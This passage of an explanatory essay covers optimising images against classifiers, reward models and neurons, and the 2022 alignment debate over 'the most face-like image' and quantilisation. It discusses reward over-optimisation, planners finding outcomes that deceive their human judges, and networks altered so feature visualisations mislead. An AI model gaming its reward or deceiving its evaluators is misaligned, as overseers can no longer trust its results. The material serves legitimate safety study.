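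A search can also adjust a diffusion sampler's starting noise to raise the classifier's score on the finished picture. Classifier guidance needs either a classifier that can handle noisy images or a rough one-step guess at the finished picture, which is often wrong when there is still a lot of noise. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues avoid both with DOODL, the method in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023). DOODL generates a complete picture with Stable Diffusion, applies an ordinary classifier to it, and back-propagates through all 50 sampling steps to find how the starting noise should change. It usually repeats this 10 to 50 times.

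Storing all the intermediate results would take nearly a terabyte of memory, so the method used a reversible sampler that could recompute them. Each round still took about 45 seconds, compared with 6 seconds to generate an ordinary picture.

After each change, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length, which prevents the search from drifting towards zero or far outwards. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, so its length is nearly always close to 128. Noise of the right length can still be atypical, as the extreme point in the example with two normal classes showed. DOODL also limits the size of each change, adds a little fresh noise and runs for relatively few rounds, which probably helps to keep the noise typical in other respects.

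Wallace and colleagues used classifiers to make Stable Diffusion draw bird species, dog breeds and aircraft types that it rarely got right from their names. DOODL lowered the FID by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while guidance with one-step guesses raised it for all three. Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft improved least because the types differ in subtle structure and have little texture for the classifier to use.

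DOODL maximises a classifier's response and still returns realistic pictures, as the searches through a face generator mostly did.

### Learned rewards

A sampler can also be guided by a learned reward instead of a class score. A learned reward is a network that predicts how much people will like an image. Wallace and colleagues used one that rates an image's appearance from 1 to 10 based on its CLIP representation. With their method, DOODL, they converted real photographs into starting noise and adjusted the noise to bring the resulting image's rating closer to 10. Five raters judged whether each of 96 edited photographs had kept its content and become more appealing, and DOODL succeeded more often than one-step guidance.

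A developer can instead fine-tune the diffusion model's weights, so that every later sample tends to get a higher reward. If r(x) is the reward, p the original model and q the fine-tuned one, a common objective is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p),

where the average runs over samples from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, penalises the new model for leaving the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

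q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β).

If r(x) is log p(y | x), this is the tilted distribution again, with w = 1/β. *REPA-G* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards the visual features of a chosen picture, and its target has the same form. Its appendix notes that guidance generally does not reach this target exactly. Fine-tuning trains the model towards the target directly, but may also fall short in practice.

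Without the penalty, the best q produces only the image with the highest reward, so fine-tuning becomes another way to search for a maximum-score image, with the reward network in place of the classifier. The samples should first become more alike and more exaggerated, as they do under strong guidance. If training continues, they should begin to show defects that the reward network wrongly scores highly, and these defects depend on the network.

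The normal example shows how the penalty delays this. Let the reward be m·x, let the original model be centred at zero, and suppose that the reward agrees with people's preferences only up to twice the normal pattern strength. If training follows the gradient of the objective with respect to the model's centre, the pattern strength after time t is

(1 − e^(−βt))/β.

Without a penalty, the strength is t, so it passes 2 after two units of time. With β = 0.1 it passes 2 after 2.2 units, and with β = 0.4 it does so after 4.0 units and then levels off at 2.5. With β = 0.5 it approaches 2 but never passes it. The penalty prevents over-optimisation only if β is large enough, and choosing β requires knowing roughly where the reward stops being reliable.

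## Tests with human observers and with neurons in the visual cortex

A learned reward predicts how people will judge an image. Other experiments collect people's judgements directly. Some of these test whether maximum-activation images help people predict how a unit will respond to photographs, so each judgement can be marked right or wrong.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that strongly activated a chosen channel of GoogLeNet and one from the opposite end of the channel's range. Beside them were nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. Participants had to pick the photograph that belonged with the strongly activating references. The references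 were synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others, and some trials had no references.

The experiment tested ten people on 45 channels from nine layers. They were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were right in close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic references and 84% with photographs.

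The synthetic images therefore carry information about the channel, even though they look odd. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they did better. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing channels whose synthetic images are unusually easy to interpret made a significant difference.

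One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage as references, because participants then match photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that these images are meant to explain how networks respond to natural inputs. That is a fair answer for users of the method, but it doesn't establish what the participants learned. If a channel detects fur and the photographs that activate it most strongly all show dogs, a participant can match dogs with dogs without noticing that the fur matters.

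### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which that shortcut fails. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a square patch. In one copy the patch hid the area that most affected the channel's activation, and in the other an area that affected it little. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. If the photograph shows a dog, both copies show the same dog, so recognising it doesn't help.

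The 323 online participants did no better with synthetic references than with photographs, although this task should favour synthetic images if a search separates the causes of a unit's response from what merely accompanies them. Accuracy was about the same when the references were a mixture of the two, or when they were photographs blurred everywhere except in the important area.

People who saw no references still chose correctly in 60% of trials, because some answers can be guessed. For example, always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible gives 63%. Synthetic images raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points over seeing no references. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the small benefit.

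The same team also repeated the original task online with 260 people and found an even larger advantage for photographs.

| Task | Participants | Synthetic references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a photograph (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | 10 | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| The same, online (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 260 | 65% | 84% | not tested |
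| Choose between covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 323 | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

All these results come from GoogLeNet and one method of making the images. The patches were also large squares, which can't isolate a small feature precisely. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended this kind of test to nine vision models. People found the units no easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more images. The latest models seemed harder to understand than older ones, so GoogLeNet's age probably doesn't explain the weak results.

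Even a perfect picture of what activates a unit may not show how the network uses it. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that a unit can respond strongly to an image without contributing much to the network's prediction. They therefore select the photographs in which the unit contributed most to a particular class score. For one channel and the class "dog", these photographs showed fur.

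### Activations that photographs don't reach

Borowski and colleagues found that the synthetic images nearly always activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. That might explain why people learned less from the synthetic images, since a channel's behaviour at ten times its normal maximum may not resemble its behaviour on photographs.

To remove this difference, they stopped the search as soon as the activation matched that of the strongly activating photographs. This is similar to the overshooting test proposed earlier for classifiers. The resulting images were no more natural than the usual synthetic images. They had much less colour contrast and showed hardly any meaningful features.

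Pushing the activation too high is therefore not the only reason these images look strange. A search that starts from noise can reach an ordinary activation without producing anything recognisable, just as the evolved images reached ordinary confidence in AlexNet. Raising the activation further made the pictures easier to interpret, perhaps because it strengthened a pattern that was still faint when the activation matched that of the photographs. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if the search started from a natural image.

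### Networks altered to give a misleading picture

A more direct test of the method is to build a unit whose behaviour is already known and check whether its maximum-activation image reveals that behaviour. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) does this by altering networks so that a unit's maximum-activation image shows an arbitrary pattern unrelated to how the unit responds to natural images.

A simplified formula shows why this is possible. Let a(x) be the response of a dog detector and b(x) the response of a detector for some unrelated pattern. Let d(x) be the output of a third detector, which is 0 for photographs and 1 for the kinds of image that a search from noise passes through. The combined unit is

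u(x) = (1 − d(x)) a(x) + d(x) b(x).

On photographs, u(x) equals a(x), so the unit detects dogs and the network classifies as well as before. A search from noise starts where d(x) is 1, so it follows the gradient of b(x) and returns the unrelated pattern. Someone who saw only that pattern would misjudge what the unit detects in photographs.

We can infer the rest of a function from one high point found by a search only if we know something else about the function. In the example with two normal classes, the log-odds are linear, so the maximum-score image shows which pattern the classifier measures in every image. For a unit like u(x), the same search shows nothing about how the unit responds to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* makes this argument in general form and concludes that feature visualisation can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural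 networks in general.

Somebody has to build the misleading unit on purpose, so its existence doesn't show that ordinary training produces such units. But *Don't trust your eyes* also reports that unaltered networks process maximum-activation images very differently from photographs, which fits Borowski and colleagues' tenfold activations. A practical safeguard is to test whether the unit responds to photographs that contain the pictured feature and stops responding when the feature is removed.

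### Images that make two models disagree

People's judgements can also test whole classifiers. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that two models classify differently. If model A sees a 7 where model B sees a 3, at least one of them must disagree with a human observer. The search maximises

min{P_A(7 | x), 1 − P_A(3 | x), P_B(3 | x), 1 − P_B(7 | x)},

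where P_A and P_B are the models' probabilities. Each model had a separate yes-or-no output for every digit, so it could see several digits in an image or none. Suppose A gives 90% for "7" and 5% for "3", while B gives 80% for "3" and 10% for "7". The smallest of the four terms is then 0.8, which exceeds the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required. Every search started from random noise and used no image prior.

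One study compared nine models of handwritten digits. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed about an image, it usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier assigned it a different digit with high confidence. Training one of the classifiers on many images without digits did not solve this problem. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with a generative model, the image was nearly always recognisable as the digit that the generative model assigned.

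These generative models classify an image by how probable it is under a separate model of each digit. Their output for "7" therefore rises with the image's probability density among sevens, unlike an ordinary classifier's output. A search that raises this output moves towards the mode of that class. The recognisable digits therefore reflect both a different objective and a different way of learning.

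Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits. Golan and colleagues measured how closely each model's probabilities correlated with the ratings. The correlation was highest for a generative model that trains a separate network, a variational autoencoder, on each digit and compares how well each network accounts for the image. Splitting an ordinary classifier into ten separate networks did not produce the same benefit, so the advantage didn't come from having one network per digit.

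A second experiment compared seven models of the small CIFAR-10 photographs with ratings from 60 people. The joint energy model, which learns both to classify images and to estimate their density, predicted the ratings best. An ordinary classifier with the same architecture did significantly worse. These two models give the closest comparison of the two kinds of learning, but only the joint model adjusted its representation of each image towards higher density before answering.

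Several details weaken the case for generative learning. The simplest generative model, which places a Gaussian bump on every training image, did well on digits but came last on CIFAR-10, so a generative model must also represent the distribution well. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the joint energy model was not significantly better than adversarially trained classifiers. On ordinary test images alone, some ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the best generative model did, for both digits and photographs. The generative advantage therefore appears mainly on images unlike the training data, which are the images that a search for a maximum usually finds.

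No model predicted the ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

### Comparing models of faces

Newer work on faces gives more mixed results. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) trained six networks with the same basic architecture. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Two were variational autoencoders, which compress a face into 500 numbers and reconstruct it. One of these was also trained on photographs and the other on generated faces. The fifth network learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that a graphics program used to draw a face. The sixth learned to classify images into the ordinary ImageNet classes.

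864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked. The pairs showed generated faces seen from the front, generated faces in varied poses, or realistic portraits from StyleGAN3. Half the sets of pairs were random, and the other half came from a search for pairs on which the six networks disagreed. With random pairs of frontal faces, all six predicted the judgements about equally well, so the search was needed to tell the networks apart.

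No single approach did best on every set of images. On generated faces in varied poses, inverse rendering and the autoencoder trained on photographs did best. On StyleGAN3 portraits, the network trained to identify people from photographs did best overall. When Guo and colleagues pooled the results, that network, inverse rendering and the ImageNet classifier tied for first, and both autoencoders did worse.

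The autoencoders are the networks in this comparison that learn the distribution of face images, so their weaker result counts against a simple reading of Golan and colleagues' findings. Guo and colleagues suggest that reconstructing every pixel forces a network to preserve details that people ignore when they compare faces. However, judging how different two faces look is a different task from deciding whether an image contains a 7. The face pairs also consisted only of images that people could recognise as faces, so the face study doesn't test how the networks would respond to noise or fragments.

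### A search guided by a neuron

The visual cortex of monkeys contains neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. Searching for the image that excites such a neuron most is the biological counterpart of searching for the image that maximizes a classifier's score. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) carried out this search in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* and asked people whether the results looked like faces.

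They measured a neuron's preference for faces by

(r_face − r_other) / (r_face + r_other),

where each r is the neuron's average firing rate for that kind of image, minus its background rate. They counted a neuron in the relevant part of the cortex as a face neuron if the result exceeded 0.5, which means that it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

A computer can't back-propagate through a monkey's brain, so XDream searches for images without using a gradient. It starts by showing the monkey a set of noise images while electrodes record a neuron's firing rate. A genetic algorithm keeps the images that produced the highest rates and introduces variations, a generative network produces the next set, and the cycle repeats. The loop is closed because the neuron's responses determine which images come next, without any model of the neuron.

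The resulting images activated face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron's firing rate rose above its background rate by 26 spikes a second for human faces, 18 for monkey faces, and 64 for the images evolved for it.

### Do the evolved images look like faces?

Bardon and colleagues showed people 39 images evolved for face neurons and 47 evolved for neurons that did not prefer faces. They ran six experiments online, with at least 25 responses to each image. They also used the generator to reconstruct photographs of faces as closely as possible, to find out how much distortion came from the generator itself.

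In one experiment, people chose the best of five labels for an image, and the table shows how often they chose "face" when it was one of the options. Other people said whether an image contained a face or rated how face-like it was from 1 to 5.

| Images | Chose "face" | Saw a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 97% | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | almost always | 84% | 3.1 |
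| Evolved for face neurons | 44% | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for other neurons | 27% | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | rarely | 5% | 1.2 |

The remaining experiments gave similar results. When people described images evolved for face neurons in one word of their choice, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14%, while 4% of answers were "face". When they had to say which of two photographs an evolved image resembled more, they chose a dog slightly more often than a face. When asked to click on the mouth, they agreed much less about its position than they did for real faces, but slightly more than for images evolved for other neurons.

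So the evolved images contain something face-like, but most people don't see a face in them. Among natural images, the average correlation between a face neuron's firing rate and people's ratings was 0.44, and neurons that were more face-selective tended to follow the ratings even when the images contained no faces. The evolved images don't fit this pattern, because they combine very high firing rates with low ratings. A researcher who had only the natural images might have concluded that the neurons measure how face-like an image is.

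Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that usually occur in faces, rather than to the category "face". A classifier's score can likewise rank photographs sensibly and still be high for an image that nobody would recognise. A strong response to a non-face is not unique to artificial networks, and it isn't necessarily a defect, since monkeys recognise faces well.

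### From one neuron to a whole perceiver

The generator limits what the search can find. It can draw approximate objects but not realistic photographs, which is why even its redrawn faces received an average rating of only 3.1. This limit can't explain the whole result, because the generator could draw recognisable faces. People saw a face in 84% of the redrawn faces but in only 19% of the images evolved for face neurons.

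The generator may also have kept the search from finding stranger images, such as the noise that pixel searches find for classifiers. XDream's search is much weaker than gradient ascent, because it can try only as many images as the monkey will look at during a recording. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a face neuron would respond to adversarial noise, or how far its firing rate could rise under a longer search.

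Another mismatch is that the neurons came from monkeys but the judges were people. Monkeys might see a face where people don't, and they can't describe an image in a word. People most often described the evolved images as "monkey", although real monkey faces received ratings of at least 3, well above the evolved images' average.

A single neuron is only a small part of the system an animal sees with. The brain could combine many neurons that each respond to some feature of faces, and recognise a face only when enough of these features occur together in the right arrangement. If so, an image evolved for one neuron can excite it strongly without the animal seeing a face. Bardon and colleagues accept that a population of neurons may represent the category even if single neurons do not.

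The closest equivalent of a face neuron in an artificial network is a unit in a hidden layer, not the class score, which combines the responses of many such units. The closest human equivalent of a class score would be a person's judgement of how face-like an image is. None of these experiments searched for a face by showing people images and keeping those with the highest ratings. Such a search might produce a caricature, but it would look like a face to the people who rated it.

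## The argument over the most face-like image in AI alignment

The 2022 dispute used faces as an analogy for human values. Many people in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, hold that values are fragile. They argue that a system that learned nearly everything people care about but missed one part might create a world people would find worthless. Grace replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face. But systems trained on faces don't leave out the nose, Grace argued, so a learned model of human values need not leave out anything vital either.

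Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered on Twitter that someone should wake him when the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he accepted that AI systems can work out what a face is, but said the "faciest possible thing" they come up with doesn't look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections, another being that people might not be able to aim a system at a human concept, even one it had learned.

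The commenter cfoster0 found the word "faciest" confused. A machine-learning researcher would take it to mean the face at the densest point of the generator's latent space, which a GAN or a diffusion model produces when its Gaussian latents are set to zero. cfoster0 posted the result for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of NVIDIA's face generator, and it was an ordinary face. cfoster0 also asked why the image that maximises the face score of a classifier or discriminator would matter, if that was what Soares meant, since nobody generates faces that way.

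Another commenter replied that the maximum-score image is the right comparison, because an AI system with a goal would look for the outcome that scores highest. The commenter compared this to wanting a really good essay, which means looking for the one that scores highest on quality, not the most probable one.

The exchange conflates three questions: whether a network can learn a concept such as "face" or "good outcome", whether its measure of that concept stays accurate under a hard search for high scores, and which operation a capable AI system would perform.

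### Can a network learn the whole concept?

The face generators support Grace here, since StyleGAN learned from photographs alone that faces have noses. One commenter compared a face generator, which maps random noise to realistic portraits, with a value function, which would map predicted states of the world to the scores a person would give them. Both functions are complicated, the commenter argued, but networks have learned the first very well, so they can probably learn the second too.

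Looking at samples reveals the omission of common features much better than the omission of rare ones. If a generator never drew noses, every portrait would look wrong. But if one real portrait in 1,000 shows an eyepatch, even a perfect generator has a 61% chance of producing none in 500 samples, and a viewer then couldn't tell it from a generator that never draws eyepatches. Someone who fears that a model of human values will miss a rare but vital case can therefore accept that all the portraits look fine and still hold that fear.

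The comparison with faces is older than Grace's essay. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers build what they learned into more capable machines as their basic emotional values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would not mistake the smiley faces for happy humans.

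Hibbard's reply depends on the assumption that a recogniser that is accurate on ordinary examples is also accurate on whatever a search finds. The fooling images show that this assumption can be badly wrong.

The 2022 commenters disagreed about what Yudkowsky had been worried about. Some said he had always worried about motivation, because a powerful AI would understand human values but not care about them. Another quoted him from 2008, when he had called the real problem one of communication, because no set of training examples fully marks out the boundaries of a category like "good". The success of face generators is good news if the problem is communication, since networks have since learned many fuzzy categories from examples. But it provides little evidence about motivation, because a system can contain an accurate model of what people want without using it to choose its actions.

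On either account, an accurate model of human values is useful for setting an AI's goals only if it exists while people can still change those goals. One of Yudkowsky's defenders granted that the AI of 2022 had learned human concepts surprisingly well, but doubted that AI would fully grasp "good" early enough.

### Does the learned measure survive a search?

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed this question in a recorded conversation. Fernandez thought the passage on values was the best part of the essay, even though he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 60–70% or higher if people build human-level AI. Erdil said he worried less than Grace did, but not because of her arguments.

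Fernandez would trust the generator to draw a face even if the fate of the world depended on the drawing. Erdil answered that this only tests the generator on the task it was trained for. He asked whether anyone would let an arbitrarily powerful optimiser act on what the model had learned about faces. He thought that plainly unsafe, even though nobody can see from the portraits where the model is wrong about faces. A badly aligned AI would look just as good in situations like those it was trained on.

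His other argument was about rare errors. He guessed that a million portraits from a GAN would include one or two very unrealistic ones. (The real number is probably higher, since people use truncation partly because failures are common enough to be a nuisance.) A bad portrait does no harm, and the developer can correct the model afterwards. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls this low-stakes learning. Good average performance does not limit the damage when a single mistake can be catastrophic.

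A search makes rare errors much more likely to matter. Suppose a generator draws a grotesque face once in a million samples, and a learned measure mistakenly rates that face above all others. A user who draws one sample has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the face. With the same generator and measure, a user who draws a million samples and keeps the highest-rated one gets it 63% of the time, and a user who does this with ten million samples is almost certain to get it.

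Erdil and Fernandez agreed that the analogy is weakest when applied to actions in the world. People can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly, because a picture that looks like a face to everyone is a picture of a face. They can't judge the results of actions as reliably. Fernandez gave the example of making sure that a diamond is still in a room, where many outcomes look like success to a human observer but aren't. A commenter elsewhere argued that the problem would remain even if many perfectly diligent human judges replaced the learned measure. A hard search for outcomes they approve of would still find some that only look good, because deceiving the judges may be easier than doing the task.

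The image experiments leave out this last problem. Anyone could see that the fooling images didn't match their labels, so the experimenters could tell the search had gone wrong. The experiments do support Erdil's narrower claim that a measure can work on ordinary inputs and fail under search, though adversarial training makes the failure much less severe.

One of Grace's defenders replied that her claim was that learned models of faces don't omit anything important, not that discriminators resist a search. The defender also did not find it obvious that alignment needs a measure that withstands every search.

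### Would a capable system look for a maximum?

The fullest case that it would not came from a commenter who expected future AI systems to plan somewhat as diffusion models draw. Such a planner would have two parts. A generative model, trained on human behaviour or on simulations inside a learned model of the world, would produce realistic plans. A second network would estimate how good each plan's results are, and the planner would sample from

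P(plan | good outcome),

as a guided sampler draws an image to fit a text prompt. The planner never maximises the estimate alone, so the maximum-score image is the wrong picture of how it would fail.

In the commenter's view, a grotesque face corresponds to a plan that couldn't happen, which therefore wouldn't work. The dangerous failure is more like a perfectly realistic picture of a corpse produced in response to a request for a happy person. It occurs when a very capable generator is paired with a network too weak to tell good plans from bad ones, so the remedy would be to keep improving the two together. The commenter was also encouraged that networks could recognise images very well long before any could generate realistic ones. If plans are similar, judging them may prove easier than making them.

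The argument assumes that an unrealistic plan is ineffective, which isn't always true. A generative model may give a plan a low probability because the plan would fail, or only because nobody has tried anything like it. High density is no guarantee either, since the maximum-score point in the example with two normal classes was far denser than a typical sample.

Defenders of Soares replied that he was talking about AI capable of reshaping the world, and that samplers are a poor guide to such AI. A model that samples from human behaviour performs at roughly human level. To go well beyond that, they argued, developers must either combine specialised systems by hand or use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise a reward and regularly produces the failures at issue. Many reinforcement learning systems pair an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how good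 they are. If people stop providing new labels, the critic stops improving and the actor can drift towards actions the critic overrates. The planner's advocate answered that simulations inside a world model can also go beyond what humans have done.

We cannot tell from images which design will prevail, but they do show that there are options between sampling and maximising. As w grows, the tilted distribution p(x) p(y | x)^w moves from the first to the second. The planner's advocate in effect accepted this, remarking that giving the second network more influence yields plans with higher estimated value that are less and less realistic. So a planner that samples can still gradually run into the same problem as one that maximises, if its developers keep raising the weight because the estimates improve.

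### Checking the claims about images and essays

cfoster0's claim about zero latents holds for GANs as a description of what the picture looks like, though the face at zero isn't a mode of StyleGAN. For diffusion models the claim is doubtful, since a start from exactly zero noise can give artefacts.

The commenter who brought up essays added that the most probable essay is a single word. Nobody in the exchange offered a test of this claim, but the empty translations support it, and the effect should be stronger for essays because they are longer.

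The same commenter said that correcting for length makes the best essay one word repeated to the end. The translation searches don't test this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a model gives the first five repetitions a probability of 1% each and, once the pattern is established, gives each of the next 995 a probability of 99%. The geometric mean is about 97% per word, which no interesting essay could match.

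Several people expected the image that maximises the score from a face GAN's discriminator to be horrifying. One predicted that it would look at least as strange as DeepDream's pictures, but said they had not tried it. No published test seems to exist, but noise seems more likely than a monstrous face. The image also would not be "the most face-like" one, because a discriminator only distinguishes real portraits from generated ones.

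That commenter also predicted that a GAN would start drawing strange, nonhuman images if its discriminator stopped training while its generator continued. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by mapping every latent to the image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Training the generator is then a search for the discriminator's maximum, done by adjusting the generator's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned in 2014 that a generator trained too long against an unchanging discriminator may map too many latents to the same image. Their warning supports the idea that the images would become less varied, but it doesn't establish what they would look like.

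The most specific prediction concerned a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except those with faces. The commenter who made it expected that using a classifier to guide such a model towards faces would be very fiddly or impossible, and that the results would be nightmarish. This too seems untested, but the formula for tilting gives some reason to believe it. Suppose one in 10¹² of the model's images is a face, to which the classifier gives 100%, and one in a million is some other pattern, to which it mistakenly gives 99%. At w = 5 the pattern is still about 950,000 times as common as the faces. They become equally common only at a w of about 1,375, and a real sampler would break down long before that.

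But the prediction assumes that the classifier contributes little information about how faces look. Searches on adversarially trained classifiers and on CLIP have produced recognisable pictures without a generative model, so the planner's advocate overstated a similar assumption, that a network trained only to recognise images doesn't hold enough information to generate good ones. A robust face classifier might therefore supply much of the information about faces missing from the diffusion model's training data. An experimenter could test this by removing faces from a training collection, training a diffusion model on the rest, and guiding it once with an ordinary classifier and once with a robust one.

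One participant suspected that an image optimised for the human brain's face-detecting circuits would look eerie too. The images evolved to activate single face neurons in monkeys are consistent with this, but the same may not hold for a whole observer.

### What staying close to a prior costs

Everyone in the exchange accepted that a generative model keeps guided images realistic. The commenter who predicted nightmarish faces objected that it does so by sacrificing quality for typicality. This loses little quality with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one, but a good future might look very strange to people today.

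The trade can be measured for images. Augustin and colleagues' search through Stable Diffusion reached about 59% of the activation that direct changes to the pixels did, and few people would mind the difference. For plans, the loss could matter. A planner trained only on surgery from before 1840 would give a very low probability to operating on a patient under ether, even though that was far better than the usual practice of operating without anesthetic.

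Another problem is that a planner with an imperfect model of the world stays close to familiar plans rather than familiar outcomes. It may avoid a harmless action because it is new, and accept a familiar action whose results have become harmful.

The planner's advocate thought that this drawback would shrink with training, because plans that were once novel would become typical if the generative model kept learning from its own simulated plans. The advocate added that people can imagine strange futures fairly easily.

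### Sampling from the best few per cent

Quantilisation is a middle course between drawing a sample and searching for the maximum. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2015. It needs a base distribution p(x), such as the plans a competent person might come up with, a score for ranking them, and a fraction q. With q set to 1%, a quantiliser could draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, rank them by score and pick one of the top ten at random. The resulting distribution is

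Q(x) = p(x)/q if x is in the top fraction q by score, and 0 otherwise.

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under p) / q.

The bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or how the score fails to reflect it. If the base distribution produces a disastrous plan once in a billion draws, a quantiliser with q = 1% produces one at most once in ten million. A search for the highest score has no such limit, because the score may overrate a disastrous plan. Among all distributions that keep every plan within the 1/q limit, the quantiliser also has the highest average score.

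The penalty used in fine-tuning on a learned reward, which leads to the factor exp(r/β), protects less well than the quantiliser against a rare, large error in the score. Suppose β is 1 and the one-in-a-billion disaster is mistakenly given a reward 30 units above that of every other plan. Its probability relative to the other plans is then multiplied by about 10¹³, so it makes up 99.99% of the new distribution. The quantiliser caps its share at one in ten million whatever the reward.

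In the example with two normal classes, a quantiliser that samples from the top millionth of class "plus" returns images with ordinary grain and a pattern that averages about 2.6 times its normal strength. These images are caricatures, but much milder than the maximum-score image. The top millionth lies about five standard deviations out along the pattern. Doubling that distance requires a q of around 10⁻²⁴, which makes the bound on cost too loose to be useful.

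The method depends heavily on its base distribution. If no plan in it solves the problem, the top 1% won't either, which is the drawback of typicality again. If the base distribution often produces careless plans, the guarantee still allows the quantiliser to produce them up to 1/q times as often. The limit also has to apply to the whole plan, because a system that picks each of 100 successive steps from the best 10% can make a complete sequence up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

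Retraining on selected plans has a similar effect. A planner that keeps its best 1%, learns to treat them as typical and repeats the process can reach plans that the original model would almost never have produced, as the planner's advocate hoped. After five rounds, a plan can be up to ten billion times as common as at the start. A disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the original model could then be likely, and safety depends on whether the score has improved as fast as the plans have changed.
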